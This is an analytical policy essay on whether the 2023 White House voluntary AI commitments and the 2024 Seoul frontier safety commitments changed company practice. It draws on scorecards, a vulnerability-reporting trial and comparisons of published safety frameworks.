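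Companies had strong commercial reasons to protect their model weights without a pledge. Tim Fist, in CNAS's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), noted that a frontier system cost tens of millions of dollars to train and had huge commercial value. Microsoft promised to "continue" its access controls, security monitoring and investigation of insider threats, and to encrypt weights where applicable. Google had recently introduced a security framework for AI systems. The commitment may have meant more to the start-ups. Fist's colleague Bill Drexel suspected that newer laboratories did not fully recognise the threat from Chinese attempts to steal models. According to *Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon Pledge AI Safety and Security at White House*, Anthropic said on the day of the pledge that it would announce its plans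 on "cybersecurity, red teaming and responsible scaling" in the coming weeks. It is unclear whether it was about to adopt new measures or publish existing ones.

The commitment protects only weights that a company has not released, so it missed the main issue for Meta, which had published the weights of its language model Llama 2 that same week. An uncensored version of one variant appeared online within a day. The accompanying fact sheet adds only that companies should release weights intentionally and after considering the security risks. Paul Scharre of CNAS called this line "a gaping hole in the voluntary commitments".

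The next commitment concerns flaws that outsiders find after release. Companies would set up bounties, contests or prizes for people who report unsafe behaviour and other weaknesses, or include their AI systems in their existing bug bounty programmes. Microsoft had such a programme, and Google wrote that it had expanded its own to encourage research on AI safety and security. The commitment required these two companies, at most, to change which products their programmes covered. It could be new for a company with no programme, but even then it required little, since a single contest would satisfy it. Michael Depp, also at CNAS, warned that each user of an openly released model has to repair their own copy, so a careless public report can alert attackers to a weakness that remains unfixed.

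### Trust: marking, reports and research

Marking AI content is the clearest example of a practice that was unfinished when the companies signed. The commitments require "robust" watermarks or provenance data (a record of where a file came from) for AI-generated audio and images, plus tools that let people check whether a company's system made a particular item. Microsoft had co-founded the coalition that maintains C2PA, a provenance standard. In May 2023, Microsoft announced that it would use C2PA to attach signed data to images from Bing Image Creator and Microsoft Designer, and in July it expected to finish the engineering by the end of the year. Google wrote on signing day that watermarking would come "soon".

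Google launched its watermark, SynthID, on 29 August, according to Axios' *Google debuts a new way to watermark AI-generated images* (2023). Google designed the mark to survive cropping, filters and colour changes, and first offered it, as an experiment, to cloud customers who used its image generator Imagen. Google could hardly have developed this in the 39 days after it signed the commitments, so the work was probably well under way when it signed, though the pledge may have brought the launch forward.

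The watermarking commitment is weaker than its headline in two respects. It has no deadline and covers only systems that a company introduces after developing a watermark, so a slow developer could put off the duty for years. It also excludes text, so it required nothing of companies whose models produced only text. Caleb Withers of CNAS called this exclusion a missed opportunity because the most powerful systems of the day mainly produced text.

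Google (2024) traces public reports on AI models to a 2019 paper that proposed "nutrition labels" for them, which Google and others in the industry then adopted. The pledge goes further than a label. For each significant release in scope, a company must publish its safety evaluations, the model's important limitations, its effects on fairness and bias, and the results of adversarial testing. The company may withhold findings on dangerous capabilities that would be irresponsible to disclose. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 already had all of these parts. Microsoft had published Transparency Notes for its OpenAI service and 14 other AI services. It planned to rely on OpenAI's system cards for OpenAI's models, and promised similar documents, with summaries of red-teaming, for models it trained itself. WilmerHale noted that the pledge doesn't specify how detailed the reports must be, so a one-page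 report could satisfy it.

The commitment on societal risks is too vague to go beyond anyone's practice. Companies "commit generally" to empowering their trust and safety teams, advancing research on safety and privacy, and protecting children. Google had published AI principles in 2018 and had a team that reviewed new systems against them, and Anthropic and DeepMind had published their red-teaming studies in 2022. Companies can also scale back what they already do. Redmond Channel Partner (2023) reported in June that Microsoft had recently cut its Ethics and Society team, although it was also planning to hire more people for responsible AI. A pledge to keep such teams at a certain size would have constrained companies, but the commitment Microsoft signed six weeks later did not require it to reverse the cut.

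In the last commitment, companies agreed to support the use of frontier AI against problems such as climate change, cancer and cyber threats, and to help educate students and workers. Google already had projects in flood forecasting and breast cancer screening. This is hardly a safety commitment, and companies would have looked for such uses without it because the uses make good products and good publicity.

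### The argument over raised standards

White House officials acknowledged to Diamond that some of the companies had already carried out some of the commitments, but argued that the commitments as a whole would raise standards and form a "bridge to regulation". Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff who managed AI policy, expected external red-teaming to prepare the way for tests by a government regulator. Officials admitted they had no mechanism to enforce the promises, though Zients told NPR the government would use "every lever" it had.

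Critics doubted that much would change. In the Tampa Free Press article *White House Announces Artificial Intelligence Vows From Big Tech; Experts Are Unimpressed*, Jake Denton of the conservative Heritage Foundation predicted that everything would "continue on essentially as normal". According to Tech Brew (2023), the academics Emily Bender and Brandie Nonnecke also expected little from the commitments. Both pointed to the Federal Trade Commission as an effective regulator in the absence of federal AI legislation. The commission, a US consumer protection agency, had opened an investigation into OpenAI that month.

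The companies' own statements fit the codification claim fairly well. In *Moving AI governance forward*, OpenAI promised to "continue to pilot and refine" its governance practices, and a later progress report, Google's *Fulfilling the Voluntary Industry Commitments on AI* (2023), presents the pledge as building on work begun in 2014. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wrote in *Our commitments to advance safe, secure, and trustworthy AI* that the company was "expanding" its practices. These statements need some discounting, since a company that has just accepted a government's terms has an interest in appearing to have been responsible all along. Mustafa Suleyman, Inflection's chief executive, was blunter about the field, writing on the day of the pledge that AI safety had so far been "stuck in the space of ideas and meetings".

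The best reply to the critics is that all seven companies made the pledge, while only some of them already did what it promised. The clearest example is external red-teaming. OpenAI already used it, but this put no pressure on Amazon or Inflection until the shared pledge gave journalists and officials a promise to hold each company to. Fist thought the seven included most of the organisations able to build a frontier system.

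The scope clause greatly weakens this reply. A common standard matters most for companies with the weakest practices, and several of those were also behind on capability. Under the July text, they could keep releasing improved models without testing them, as long as none surpassed GPT-4. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were the most likely to have a model in scope soon, and they already did the most testing. The text did not require signatories to apply the commitments to all their new models, though some may have done so anyway.

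Microsoft's separate promises suggest that the shared commitments could have been stronger. Microsoft promised to write a safety plan before training any highly capable model, to publish a transparency report every year and to support a licensing regime for such models. Schuett and colleagues had found no public information that spring on risk assessment before training, so the safety plan went beyond both visible practice and the White House text. Microsoft trained few frontier models of its own at the time, which made the promise easier to make. Still, the eight commitments probably represent what all seven companies would accept, and at least one was willing to go further.

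### Was the Frontier Model Forum already planned?

The first visible result came on 26 July, when Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum. In their joint announcement, OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum* (2023), they promised safety research, a public library of evaluations and secure ways to share information about risks with one another and with governments. This closely matches the commitment on information sharing.

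The idea of a forum predates the signing. Microsoft's document of 19 July, two days earlier, describes a plan by the same four companies to work with the White House to "identify or establish a focused forum" on standards for safety evaluation, and to report on their progress at the end of the year. The words "identify or establish" suggest that the companies had agreed on the forum's purpose but had perhaps not decided to found a new organisation.

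The talks that led to the pledge are a more plausible cause. The four founders were the four companies whose chief executives had come to the White House in May. The Forum's announcement and the commitments both give "climate change mitigation and adaptation, early cancer detection and prevention, and combating cyber threats" as examples of society's challenges, so whoever drafted the announcement almost certainly had the White House text to hand. The founders had not yet set up an advisory board, a charter or funding arrangements, which one would expect if they had hurried to announce the Forum soon after the signing.

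The four companies also had a reason to form a joint body regardless of the pledge, because it would help them influence the rules governments were writing for AI. Confino (2023) reported in Fortune a concern that such input could produce lax policies "virtually co-written by the industry players". The four might well have formed some kind of association in 2023 or 2024 without any White House commitments. The negotiations probably determined its timing and part of its agenda, and that much counts as an added effect of the government's effort, even though the companies planned the body before they signed.

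When the Frontier Model Forum launched, the effect was limited to its four founding companies. Amazon, Meta and Inflection had made the same promise to establish or join a forum. Membership was open to developers of frontier models, which the Forum defined as models that exceed the most advanced existing ones. Read literally, that definition excludes companies behind the leaders, much as the July scope clause does. Ee and O'Brien thought the three companies could still share information case by case, but did not know whether they would join the Forum.

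## What assessors found after the White House commitments

The White House created no way to check whether companies kept their commitments, so outsiders did so. One writer sent the companies test reports to see how they would respond, journalists and a policy institute asked them what they had done, and a team of researchers scored their public documents. Apart from the test reports, most of these assessments depended on what the companies were willing to say.

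### A trial of vulnerability reporting, February 2024

The commitment on flaws found after release is the easiest to check from outside, because anyone can report a flaw. In February 2024, *How are voluntary commitments on vulnerability reporting* tested each company's reporting process by looking it up and submitting test reports. The test covered ordinary cybersecurity holes and "model vulnerabilities", a broad class that includes jailbreaks, bias and potential for misuse. Each company received a mark out of 20, with a separate mark for Google DeepMind.

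| Signed July 2023 | Mark | Signed September 2023 | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 20 | Nvidia | 20 |
| Google DeepMind | 18 | Cohere | 12 |
| Microsoft | 18 | Salesforce | 9 |
| Inflection | 16 | Adobe | 6 |
| Meta | 14 | IBM | 5 |
| Anthropic | 13 | Palantir | 5 |
| OpenAI | 12 | Scale AI | 4 |
| Amazon | 6 | Stability AI | 1 |

A company that listed a contact email address and answered queries would have scored 17 and placed in the top five. Most companies scored lower, and they handled cybersecurity reports better than reports about models. The author found every company's press contact within minutes, which suggests that companies can maintain a public contact address when they have a commercial reason to.

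The left column averages 14.6 and the right column 7.8. The September signatories had been under the pledge for five months. A working email address costs almost nothing, so expense is a poor explanation for the lowest scores. Scale AI and Stability AI apparently had little existing practice to codify, and the pledge had not yet led to any.

However, the trial only loosely tests compliance with the White House text, which asks for bounties, contests or prizes. A company can answer every email without offering any of them. The marks also reflect separate promises that some of the companies had made to the UK government, which wanted clear and public reporting processes.

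Later evidence suggests that the problem persisted. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) describes wide differences in whether and how vendors acknowledge weaknesses specific to AI. Adam Gleave leads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many frontier developers before release. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, he says that the companies listen to reports of flaws but dispute how serious the flaws are, set their own timetable for repairs and do not guarantee that they will act.

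### The first anniversary, July 2024

For the MIT Technology Review article *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What's changed?* (2024), Melissa Heikkilä asked the seven original signatories how they had addressed each commitment, and all but Inflection answered. According to Wang and colleagues, she found evidence of red-teaming, watermarking and investment in safety research, but less evidence of progress on information sharing, outside reporting of flaws and public reports. Merve Hickok, one of the outside researchers who commented, saw some good practices in the companies' own products but thought the companies were "nowhere near where we need them to be" on governance and rights, according to the University of Michigan School of Information's *Hickok tech companies nowhere near developing safe and trustworthy AI*.

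This pattern partly fits the codification claim, since several of the seven companies were already working on the three stronger areas before they signed. But Heikkilä had only brief answers from the companies, which could be expected to emphasize their strongest areas.

Transformer relied mainly on the judgement of Zach Stein-Perlman, who thought that most companies technically met most commitments, but often weakly. For example, Google, Microsoft and Meta had bug bounty programmes that excluded jailbreaks and cases of a model helping with misuse. OpenAI's programme excluded all problems with its models, which Stein-Perlman counted as a failure to meet the commitment.

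Responding to Stein-Perlman's point about self-replication, a Meta spokesperson confirmed that the company did not test specifically for a model's ability to copy itself, but said it did assess autonomous cyber capabilities, which could be a precursor. This confirmation is useful because assessors usually can't tell whether a company skipped a test or just didn't publish it. The pledge names self-replication testing, but under the July scope clause Meta may not have had a model that required it.

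Transformer also cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI rushed through its internal tests of GPT-4o, released in May 2024, in one week. A whistleblower said the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI had spent six months on safety work of all kinds for GPT-4. The pledge set no minimum time for testing, so OpenAI staff who wanted to delay the launch could cite little in it to support them.

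Grant Fergusson of EPIC, a digital rights group, complained that outsiders did not know the results of the companies' red-teaming or exactly what they tested for.

### What companies said when asked

Four months later, Miller collected updates from the original signatories for the news service MLex (*We follow safety commitments, say US AI players. But is self-regulation enough?*, 2024). All seven said that they tested their latest systems internally and externally before release. Inflection gave only a general statement from its chief executive, who said the company was continuing to work on "internal and external red-teaming".

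Microsoft began attaching provenance data to DALL-E 3 images in late 2023 and published its first annual transparency report in May 2024. The provenance data is weak evidence that the pledge had an effect, because the work was under way before Microsoft signed. The transparency report fulfilled one of the company's separate promises.

Miller noticed that none of the updates used the word "audit". The White House had not asked for audits, so the companies broke no promise. But almost all the experts Schuett and colleagues surveyed in 2023 wanted third-party audits, and the companies gave no sign of having gone beyond the commitments to provide them.

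Former employees gave a less favorable account. David Evan Harris told a Senate committee that the civic integrity and responsible AI teams he had worked on at Meta no longer existed. William Saunders said he had left OpenAI after the company cut back his team. If companies were shrinking such teams anyway, a pledge could have had an effect just by slowing the cuts, but neither man offered evidence that it had.

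The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, wrote to companies on 18 December 2024 about the White House commitments and a 2024 accord on AI and elections. Its ratings, published in *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), cover only the election accord and rest on the companies' own claims, which the institute did not check. According to its methodology, *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), 65.5% of the "not met" ratings went to companies that had sent no report, so those ratings reflect whether companies reported as much as what they did.

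The companies' replies are the useful evidence on the White House commitments. Amazon, Google, Inflection, OpenAI, Palantir and Stability AI addressed the pledge, while Microsoft wrote only about elections. Schrantz (2025), replying for Amazon, described the company's extensive in-house testing of its Nova models, as well as red-teaming methods it had developed with other companies for weapons risks and deception.

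Stability AI told the Brennan Center that it had set up an internal red-teaming programme in June 2024, nine months after it promised the White House internal red-teaming. It had also hired its first chief information security officer that March. By its own account, then, the company had no established red-teaming programme when it signed. The pledge may have led it to create one, but Stability AI was also joining several child-safety schemes that spring and summer, and it attributes the programme only to its "commitment to responsible AI practices".

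For Palantir, the commitment on reporting flaws only codified an existing practice. The company responded by pointing to a bug bounty that it had started in 2019 and expanded in 2020.

The pledge's future was in doubt by the time these replies arrived. After Donald Trump won the November 2024 election, FedScoop's *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here* found that only some of the sixteen signatories would explicitly say they would keep to it. Trump's administration later rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but Wang and colleagues note that nobody revoked the voluntary commitments.

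### The scorecard for all sixteen companies

Wang and colleagues made the first systematic assessment. Each of their 30 yes-or-no indicators is a verbatim excerpt from the White House text. They scored each company only on what it had published itself by the end of 2024, not on leaks, press reports or outside analysis. For indicators about a particular model, they assessed the company's flagship.

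Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 363 (76%), and the whole team settled the other 117. Wang and colleagues call this substantial agreement, but two people who each awarded points at random to 53% of the pairs would agree about half the time. The researchers attribute many of the disagreements to the vague wording of the commitments.

The companies scored about 53% on average. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

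The averages below for the two groups of signatories come from adding up the points in the detailed table. Apple counts only in the first column.

| Commitment | All 16 | July 2023 (7) | September 2023 (8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 35% | 57% | 21% |
| Information sharing | 53% | 75% | 38% |
| Security of model weights | 23% | 38% | 13% |
| Reporting of flaws by outsiders | 34% | 71% | 6% |
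| Marking AI images and audio | 92% | 100% | 97% |
| Public reports | 64% | 76% | 61% |
| Research on societal risks | 55% | 71% | 41% |
| AI for society's problems | 35% | 43% | 33% |
| **All 30 indicators** | **53%** | **69%** | **45%** |

The high score for marking AI content is misleading. Only eight of the companies developed models that produce images or audio, and the others received full marks because the commitment did not apply to them. Those eight still averaged 84%. Without the four indicators on marking, the overall average would fall from 53% to 47%.

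Wang and colleagues also scored generously in places, giving credit for a constructive step even where the company's other actions contradicted it. Meta, for instance, earned the point for protecting children because it partners with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

The paper's figures are inconsistent. The average for weight security is 17% in the abstract but 22.9% in the results, and Palantir's overall score is 36.7% in the text but 47% in the detailed table. Both differences arise because the table gives Palantir all three points for weight security, while the text lists it among eleven companies that scored none. With those points, the companies together have 11 of a possible 48 (22.9%), and without them 8 (17%). The paper does not explain the discrepancy, but perhaps somebody awarded the points because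 the commitment hardly applied to Palantir, which does not focus on developing foundation models.

Scale AI's score also differs between the text (36.7%) and the table (40%). The overall mean is 53% in one version of the abstract, 54% in Wang and colleagues' published version and 52% in another. These slips don't matter much for the main findings. Using the lower scores for Palantir and Scale AI would reduce the overall mean by less than one percentage point.

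### Early and late signatories

The July signatories scored 69.0% on average, and the September signatories 44.6%. The first group had slightly longer to publish evidence, but both had more than fifteen months. Wang and colleagues therefore suspect that the commitments were a better fit for the first group's business practices. If they are right, part of the 69% reflects what those companies already did before they signed. Testing this would require scores from before the pledge, which do not exist.

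The suspicion is plausible because companies that signed two months apart should have ended up with similar scores if signing had produced most of the practices, yet the September signers scored lower. The two texts differed a little, but the September version's looser scope does not obviously explain the lower scores, since on paper it covered more of a trailing company's models.

Inflection signed in July with the leading companies but scored only 37%, less than the average September signatory. The other six July signatories averaged 74% and took the top six places in the ranking. They were also the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, which Amazon and Meta had joined in May 2024. This suggests that a company's position at the frontier matters more than when it signed.

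Company size does not explain the pattern well. Apple, Nvidia, IBM and Salesforce are all very large, but none scored above 53%, while Anthropic, a much younger company, scored 80%. Some of the Forum members' lead comes from membership itself, which largely determined who received the point for a forum that shares information on risks. But that was only one of 30 indicators, and Forum members led the other ten companies by 34 percentage points.

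Inflection is only one company, however, and in the reporting trial it scored 16 out of 20, above Anthropic and OpenAI. Amazon scored 6, while Nvidia, a September signatory, scored 20. Being at the frontier may predict how much a company tests and publishes without predicting whether it reads the reports it receives.

The gap between the groups also can't show how much the pledge added, because both groups signed it. If the six leaders would have reached 70% without the pledge, it added only 4 points for them. If they would have reached 50%, it added 24. The final scores would be the same in either case.

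### Did everyone already red-team?

Commentators in 2023 described red-teaming as already common more often than any other practice. The sixteen companies earned 17 of 48 possible points, or 35%, on the three red-teaming indicators.

| Indicator | Companies with sufficient public evidence |
|---|---|
| Internal red-teaming | 7 of 16: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI |
| External red-teaming | 8 of 16: Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Scale AI, Stability AI |
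| Coverage of all the named risks | 2 of 16: Anthropic, OpenAI |

If every company had already been doing all of this openly and had kept it up, the score would be close to 100%. The claim is best supported for internal red-teaming among the original seven, where only Inflection lacked evidence. It is much weaker for the September signatories, of which only Nvidia had evidence of internal red-teaming, and for the named risks. Even at the end of 2024, Wang and colleagues could confirm full coverage only at the two companies with the best-documented testing before the pledge.

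A defender of the claim can reply that the study scores what companies disclosed, not what they did. Apart from the commitment on public reports, companies never promised to publish evidence that they had kept their commitments. A zero can therefore mean that a company did nothing or that it did the work without disclosing it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that such prominent public promises justify judging companies on what they disclose.

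The replies to the Brennan Center show how far the two can diverge.

| Company and practice | What the company said, January 2025 | Points from Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Inflection, internal red-teaming | It runs exercises before release | 0 of 1 |
| Inflection, weight security | It encrypts weights, restricts access and checks staff backgrounds | 0 of 3 |
| Inflection, marking AI content | It has no formal watermarking system yet | 4 of 4 |
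| Stability AI, internal red-teaming | It has had a programme since June 2024 | 0 of 1 |
| Amazon, external red-teaming | It developed methods with other companies that had relevant expertise | 0 of 1 |
| Palantir, reporting of flaws | Its bug bounty covers all its software | 0 of 2 |

The Brennan Center had found no material about the White House commitments from Inflection, Palantir or Stability AI before it wrote to them, so at least some of the zeros may reflect a failure to publish. Nvidia received two zeros for reporting of flaws but a perfect mark in the February trial, which suggests the same, although having a working contact point is different from offering a bounty.

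But companies can also overstate their own compliance. Meta said that it had met the commitment on information sharing by publishing details of its models, whereas Wang and colleagues counted only non-public information that it shared with other companies or governments. Salesforce cited a bug bounty without specifying that it covered the company's AI systems. Assessments based on public documents can also be too generous. OpenAI received full marks for reporting of flaws, although Stein-Perlman had found in July 2024 that its bug bounty excluded problems with its models. The company may have changed the programme by December, or it may have earned the points through other schemes.

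Incomplete disclosure only partly defends the claim that the commitments codified existing practice, because even the companies' own accounts don't support that claim for every company. Stability AI said it began its internal programme after it signed, and Meta said it did not test for self-replication. Inflection wrote in January 2025 that it was still "exploring ways to involve independent expert teams" in evaluating its models, eighteen months after it had promised to use outside experts and two months after its statement to MLex. The claim does hold up well for internal red-teaming at the leading companies.

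### Commercial incentives and new arrangements

Public reports offer a better test, because the companies did promise to disclose this information. All sixteen reported what their models can do, and all but Apple reported unsuitable uses. They would probably have published both without a pledge, since the first helps to sell the model and the second gives them some protection when a customer misuses it. They had much less to gain from publishing safety evaluations, whose results might embarrass them, and only five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) did so. The pledge's scope clauses may have excused some of the other eleven, since they did not necessarily cover every flagship model.

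Companies have a commercial reason to protect their model weights, yet their commitment to do so has the lowest average score. This is probably because companies guard their weights without describing how. Wang and colleagues accept that too much detail could help a thief, but point out that at least one company had published evidence for every indicator, so the others could probably disclose more at little risk.

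A few of the points clearly rest on things that changed after July 2023:

- All sixteen companies met the indicator on joining a forum through the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, which the government created after the first signings.
- OpenAI and Anthropic met the one on sharing information with government through their 2024 agreements with the institute.
- The six members of the Frontier Model Forum met the one on a forum that shares information about risks.

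Together these make up 24 of the 256 points the companies earned, or about 9%. The true share of new practice must be higher, because many of the other points have no start date. The 9% figure also doesn't measure the pledge's effect. Google, for instance, already belonged to general industry bodies, so it might have earned the point for joining a forum without the pledge.

The agreements with the institute are the stronger case, because the White House had asked companies in the pledge to work towards sharing information with governments. But the pledge alone was not enough to produce them. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the agreements more than a year later, once there was an institute to receive the models, and no other signatory earned the point.

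## The Seoul commitments and the safety frameworks that came before them

The White House commitments left companies free to release a model regardless of what their tests found. Anthropic closed that gap for itself on 19 September 2023, two months after it signed, by publishing the first safety framework, which it called a Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic credits the idea to ARC Evals (now METR), which was already working on a broader version.

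### How a threshold works

Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the US government's biosafety levels for dangerous biological materials. Each level pairs dangerous capabilities with the precautions Anthropic must take for a model that has them. Claude 2, its best model at the time, was at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help.

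Anthropic attached a number to the self-copying condition, which makes it the easiest to follow from test to consequence:

1. Staff give the model a list of tasks that call for the basic skills it would need to gather resources and survive online. They can fine-tune it and give it tools, at up to 1% of the cost of training it, because a thief could do the same.
2. They repeat the test every three months and whenever "effective compute" has grown fourfold. Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in training methods.
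3. If the model succeeds at half of the tasks and level 3 security is ready, Anthropic activates it and training continues. If the security is not ready, training stops.
4. Anthropic then investigates. If it finds that the test was too strict, it writes a new one, amends the policy and resumes training. If the model is close to level 3, training stays paused until the security is in place. If the model is already past level 3, Anthropic locks down the weights and its leaders consider deleting them.
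5. Before release, leading experts spend dozens of hours on each subject trying to get seriously dangerous help from the model, and they have to fail.

Anthropic set the 50% mark below the level of ability that worried it, and aimed for a roughly sixfold gap in effective compute between the two. Suppose a model would reach 50% at 100 units of effective compute and become dangerous at 600. If a test at 99 units finds nothing, the next is due at 396, so Anthropic would still catch the model in time.

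Little of the testing in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was new. Anthropic had already run similar tests for biological risks on a model similar to Claude 2, and ARC had tested that model's ability to act on its own. Anthropic wrote that its level 2 precautions for release, such as model cards and a channel for reporting harmful output, overlapped substantially with its White House commitments. The policy added a schedule for the tests and a consequence for failing them. Anthropic alone still decided whether a worrying result meant that the model was dangerous or that the test was too strict. Its board could also change the policy after consulting a trust that helps govern the company.

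### A measurement before Seoul

Five days before hosting the first AI Safety Summit, the UK government published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), which listed safety practices for frontier developers under nine headings. Six covered practices that leading companies had promised in July. The government added misuse prevention, training data controls, and "responsible capability scaling", its name for the approach Anthropic had just adopted. That last heading included setting risk thresholds in advance, tying precautions to them, and preparing to pause.

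The UK government wrote that some developers already followed some of these practices, while academics and civil society groups were still considering others. It did not require any of the practices, but it had asked leading companies to publish their own policies under the same nine headings. It lists replies from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and 13 other researchers then compared the replies, except Inflection's, with the 42 practices they counted in the government's list. Their review, *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best*, came from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a research centre in Cambridge. They gave a company two points for each practice it met, one if it "maybe" met it and none if it did not. At least two people checked every score.

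| Company | Score | Responsible capability scaling policy, October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% | Published |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | In preparation |
| Microsoft | 75% | Referred to OpenAI's unfinished policy |
| OpenAI | 74% | In preparation |
| Amazon | 58% | None published |
| Meta | 48% | None published |

The percentages give half credit for each practice a company "maybe" met, so a company that "maybe" met all 42 would score 50%, more than Meta got. The reviewers scored what the companies had written, so Amazon may have lost points partly for its short reply, and Anthropic lost some because it apparently misread a question about training data. The list drew on what leading developers were already doing, so their higher scores partly reflect how the list was made. All six companies had signed the White House commitments three months earlier, so the scores can't serve as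 a baseline for those commitments.

They are more useful for judging the Seoul commitments, especially the last column. In October 2023, one of the six companies had published a framework with thresholds and consequences. Three others pointed to a policy still being written, which is some evidence that they would eventually have had one anyway. There is no such evidence for Amazon or Meta.

### What the Seoul text added

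The "current best practices" in the preamble of the Seoul text are the eight White House items, so that part openly codifies existing practice. In its press release, the UK government named the White House commitments among existing commitments. Tom Lue, Google DeepMind's general counsel, said in the same release that the new commitments would "help establish important best practices", which suggests that not every developer was following them yet.

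The new part begins with the duty to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. According to the text in AGORA, each company undertook to:

- set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company reduced it, and explain how it chose them
- describe the precautions that would keep the risk below those thresholds
- set out what it would do if a model reached one
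- "in the extreme", not develop or deploy a model at all if no precautions could keep its risk below the thresholds

None of this was in the White House commitments, and the last item is a pause pledge. But the companies choose the thresholds. A company that called a risk intolerable only if it was certain to kill millions of people would probably never have to pause. Companies should set thresholds with input from "trusted actors", including governments "as appropriate", but nobody has a veto. Companies can also change their approach if they publish their reasons. They must explain how, "if at all", outsiders are involved in assessing risks, so a company can comply by explaining that they aren't.

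The Seoul text covers models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones. This makes it slightly broader than the July 2023 White House text, but it still exempts a company that trails the leaders. Such a company could publish a strict framework knowing that it might never have to apply it.

### Frameworks written before the summit

Three of the sixteen original signatories already had a safety framework, according to METR. Anthropic's was eight months old, and OpenAI had published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024, four days before the Seoul announcement.

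Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024), in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, called the framework "exploratory" and aimed to have it fully implemented by early 2025, when the Seoul deadline would fall. Google had presumably seen the Seoul text by then, since it signed that week, so the matching dates are unlikely to be a coincidence.

DeepMind began the work behind the framework before the summit. It had told the UK government the previous October that it was preparing its risk management for future models, and by May it had built a set of dangerous-capability evaluations and tried them on its best models. The summit probably determined when the framework came out, but DeepMind would probably have published something similar within a year or so without it.

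It is less clear that Google DeepMind's framework would have bound the company to anything. *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the document often uses the word "aim" but never "commit". It also found no link between test results and particular precautions. METR read the document more charitably and said all three early frameworks included conditions for halting development and release. If the critique is right, the Seoul pledge went beyond Google DeepMind's framework by committing the company to act on test results, which is what distinguishes a safety framework from a testing plan.

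A broader problem with using the three frameworks as a baseline is that governments were already applying pressure before Seoul. Anthropic wrote that it had designed its first version partly in the spirit of policy proposals then emerging in the UK, the EU and the US, and OpenAI and DeepMind both announced, in replies to a government, that they were working on theirs. So the Seoul pledge added little at these companies, though governments as a whole may have added more. ARC's role suggests less government influence, since the idea came from this small non-profit and Anthropic took it up without any government requiring it.

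### Who published a framework

The deadline was the Paris summit, which began on 10 February 2025. Meta published its framework shortly beforehand, and xAI published a draft that month. Nine days after the deadline, The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, reported that most of the sixteen companies had not kept every part of the promise. It named Meta and xAI as well as Mistral AI, which had no framework at all, so its standard was stricter than whether a company had published anything.

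Four more companies had joined the commitments by the end of 2025: the chipmaker Nvidia, the American start-up Magic, and China's 01.AI and MiniMax. In December 2025, METR counted twelve published frameworks among the twenty signatories. The list was then as follows:

| Group | Published | Published something narrower | Published none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework before Seoul (3) | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI | | |
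| Other original signatories (13) | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, xAI | IBM, Samsung | Inflection, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |
| Later signatories (4) | Magic, Nvidia | | 01.AI, MiniMax |

The count does not seem to have changed since. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), revised after February 2026, lists the same twelve companies and the same six without a framework.

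The thirteen original signatories without an earlier framework are the best test of whether the pledge led more companies to publish one. Seven of them have since done so. IBM's response is the clearest example of codification, because according to METR the company summarised its existing AI governance and published no framework for severe risks. Samsung's document covers AI that runs on its devices. The other four had published nothing a year and a half after they signed. Magic's framework is weaker evidence because Magic may have written it before signing. METR mentioned it in a 2024 document, and the UK did not add new signatories until February 2025.

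Microsoft might have published a framework without the pledge, since in July 2023 it had already promised a safety plan for any highly capable model it trained. All seven companies could also expect European rules to require something similar. But Amazon and Meta had no such policy when a government asked them directly in October 2023, and both had one after pledging to publish it by a set date. For these two in particular, the pledge seems the most likely cause, or at least the reason the documents appeared when they did.

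Companies that never signed would make a useful comparison, but few are at the frontier. Stelling and colleagues name Alibaba and DeepSeek, neither of which has published a framework. The three Chinese companies that did sign have not published one either, so signing made no visible difference among Chinese developers.

Some of the new documents appear to borrow from earlier ones. According to Semafor's *Google DeepMind launches new framework to assess the dangers of AI models*, DeepMind planned to retest its models after each sixfold increase in training compute or three months of fine-tuning. Naver's framework calls for tests every three months or whenever performance has increased sixfold. Naver is unlikely to have chosen both numbers independently. This is what we would expect to see if practices spread from the leading developers, though it is easier to copy a schedule than to follow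 it.

### What the frameworks contain

METR looked for nine elements in the twelve frameworks. All twelve describe safeguards for release, some form of accountability and a way to update the policy. The elements central to the Seoul text are less common. The table shows three of them and the overall scores from Stelling and colleagues.

| Company | Capability thresholds | Conditions for halting release | Conditions for halting development | Score |
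|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | 34% |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | 33% |
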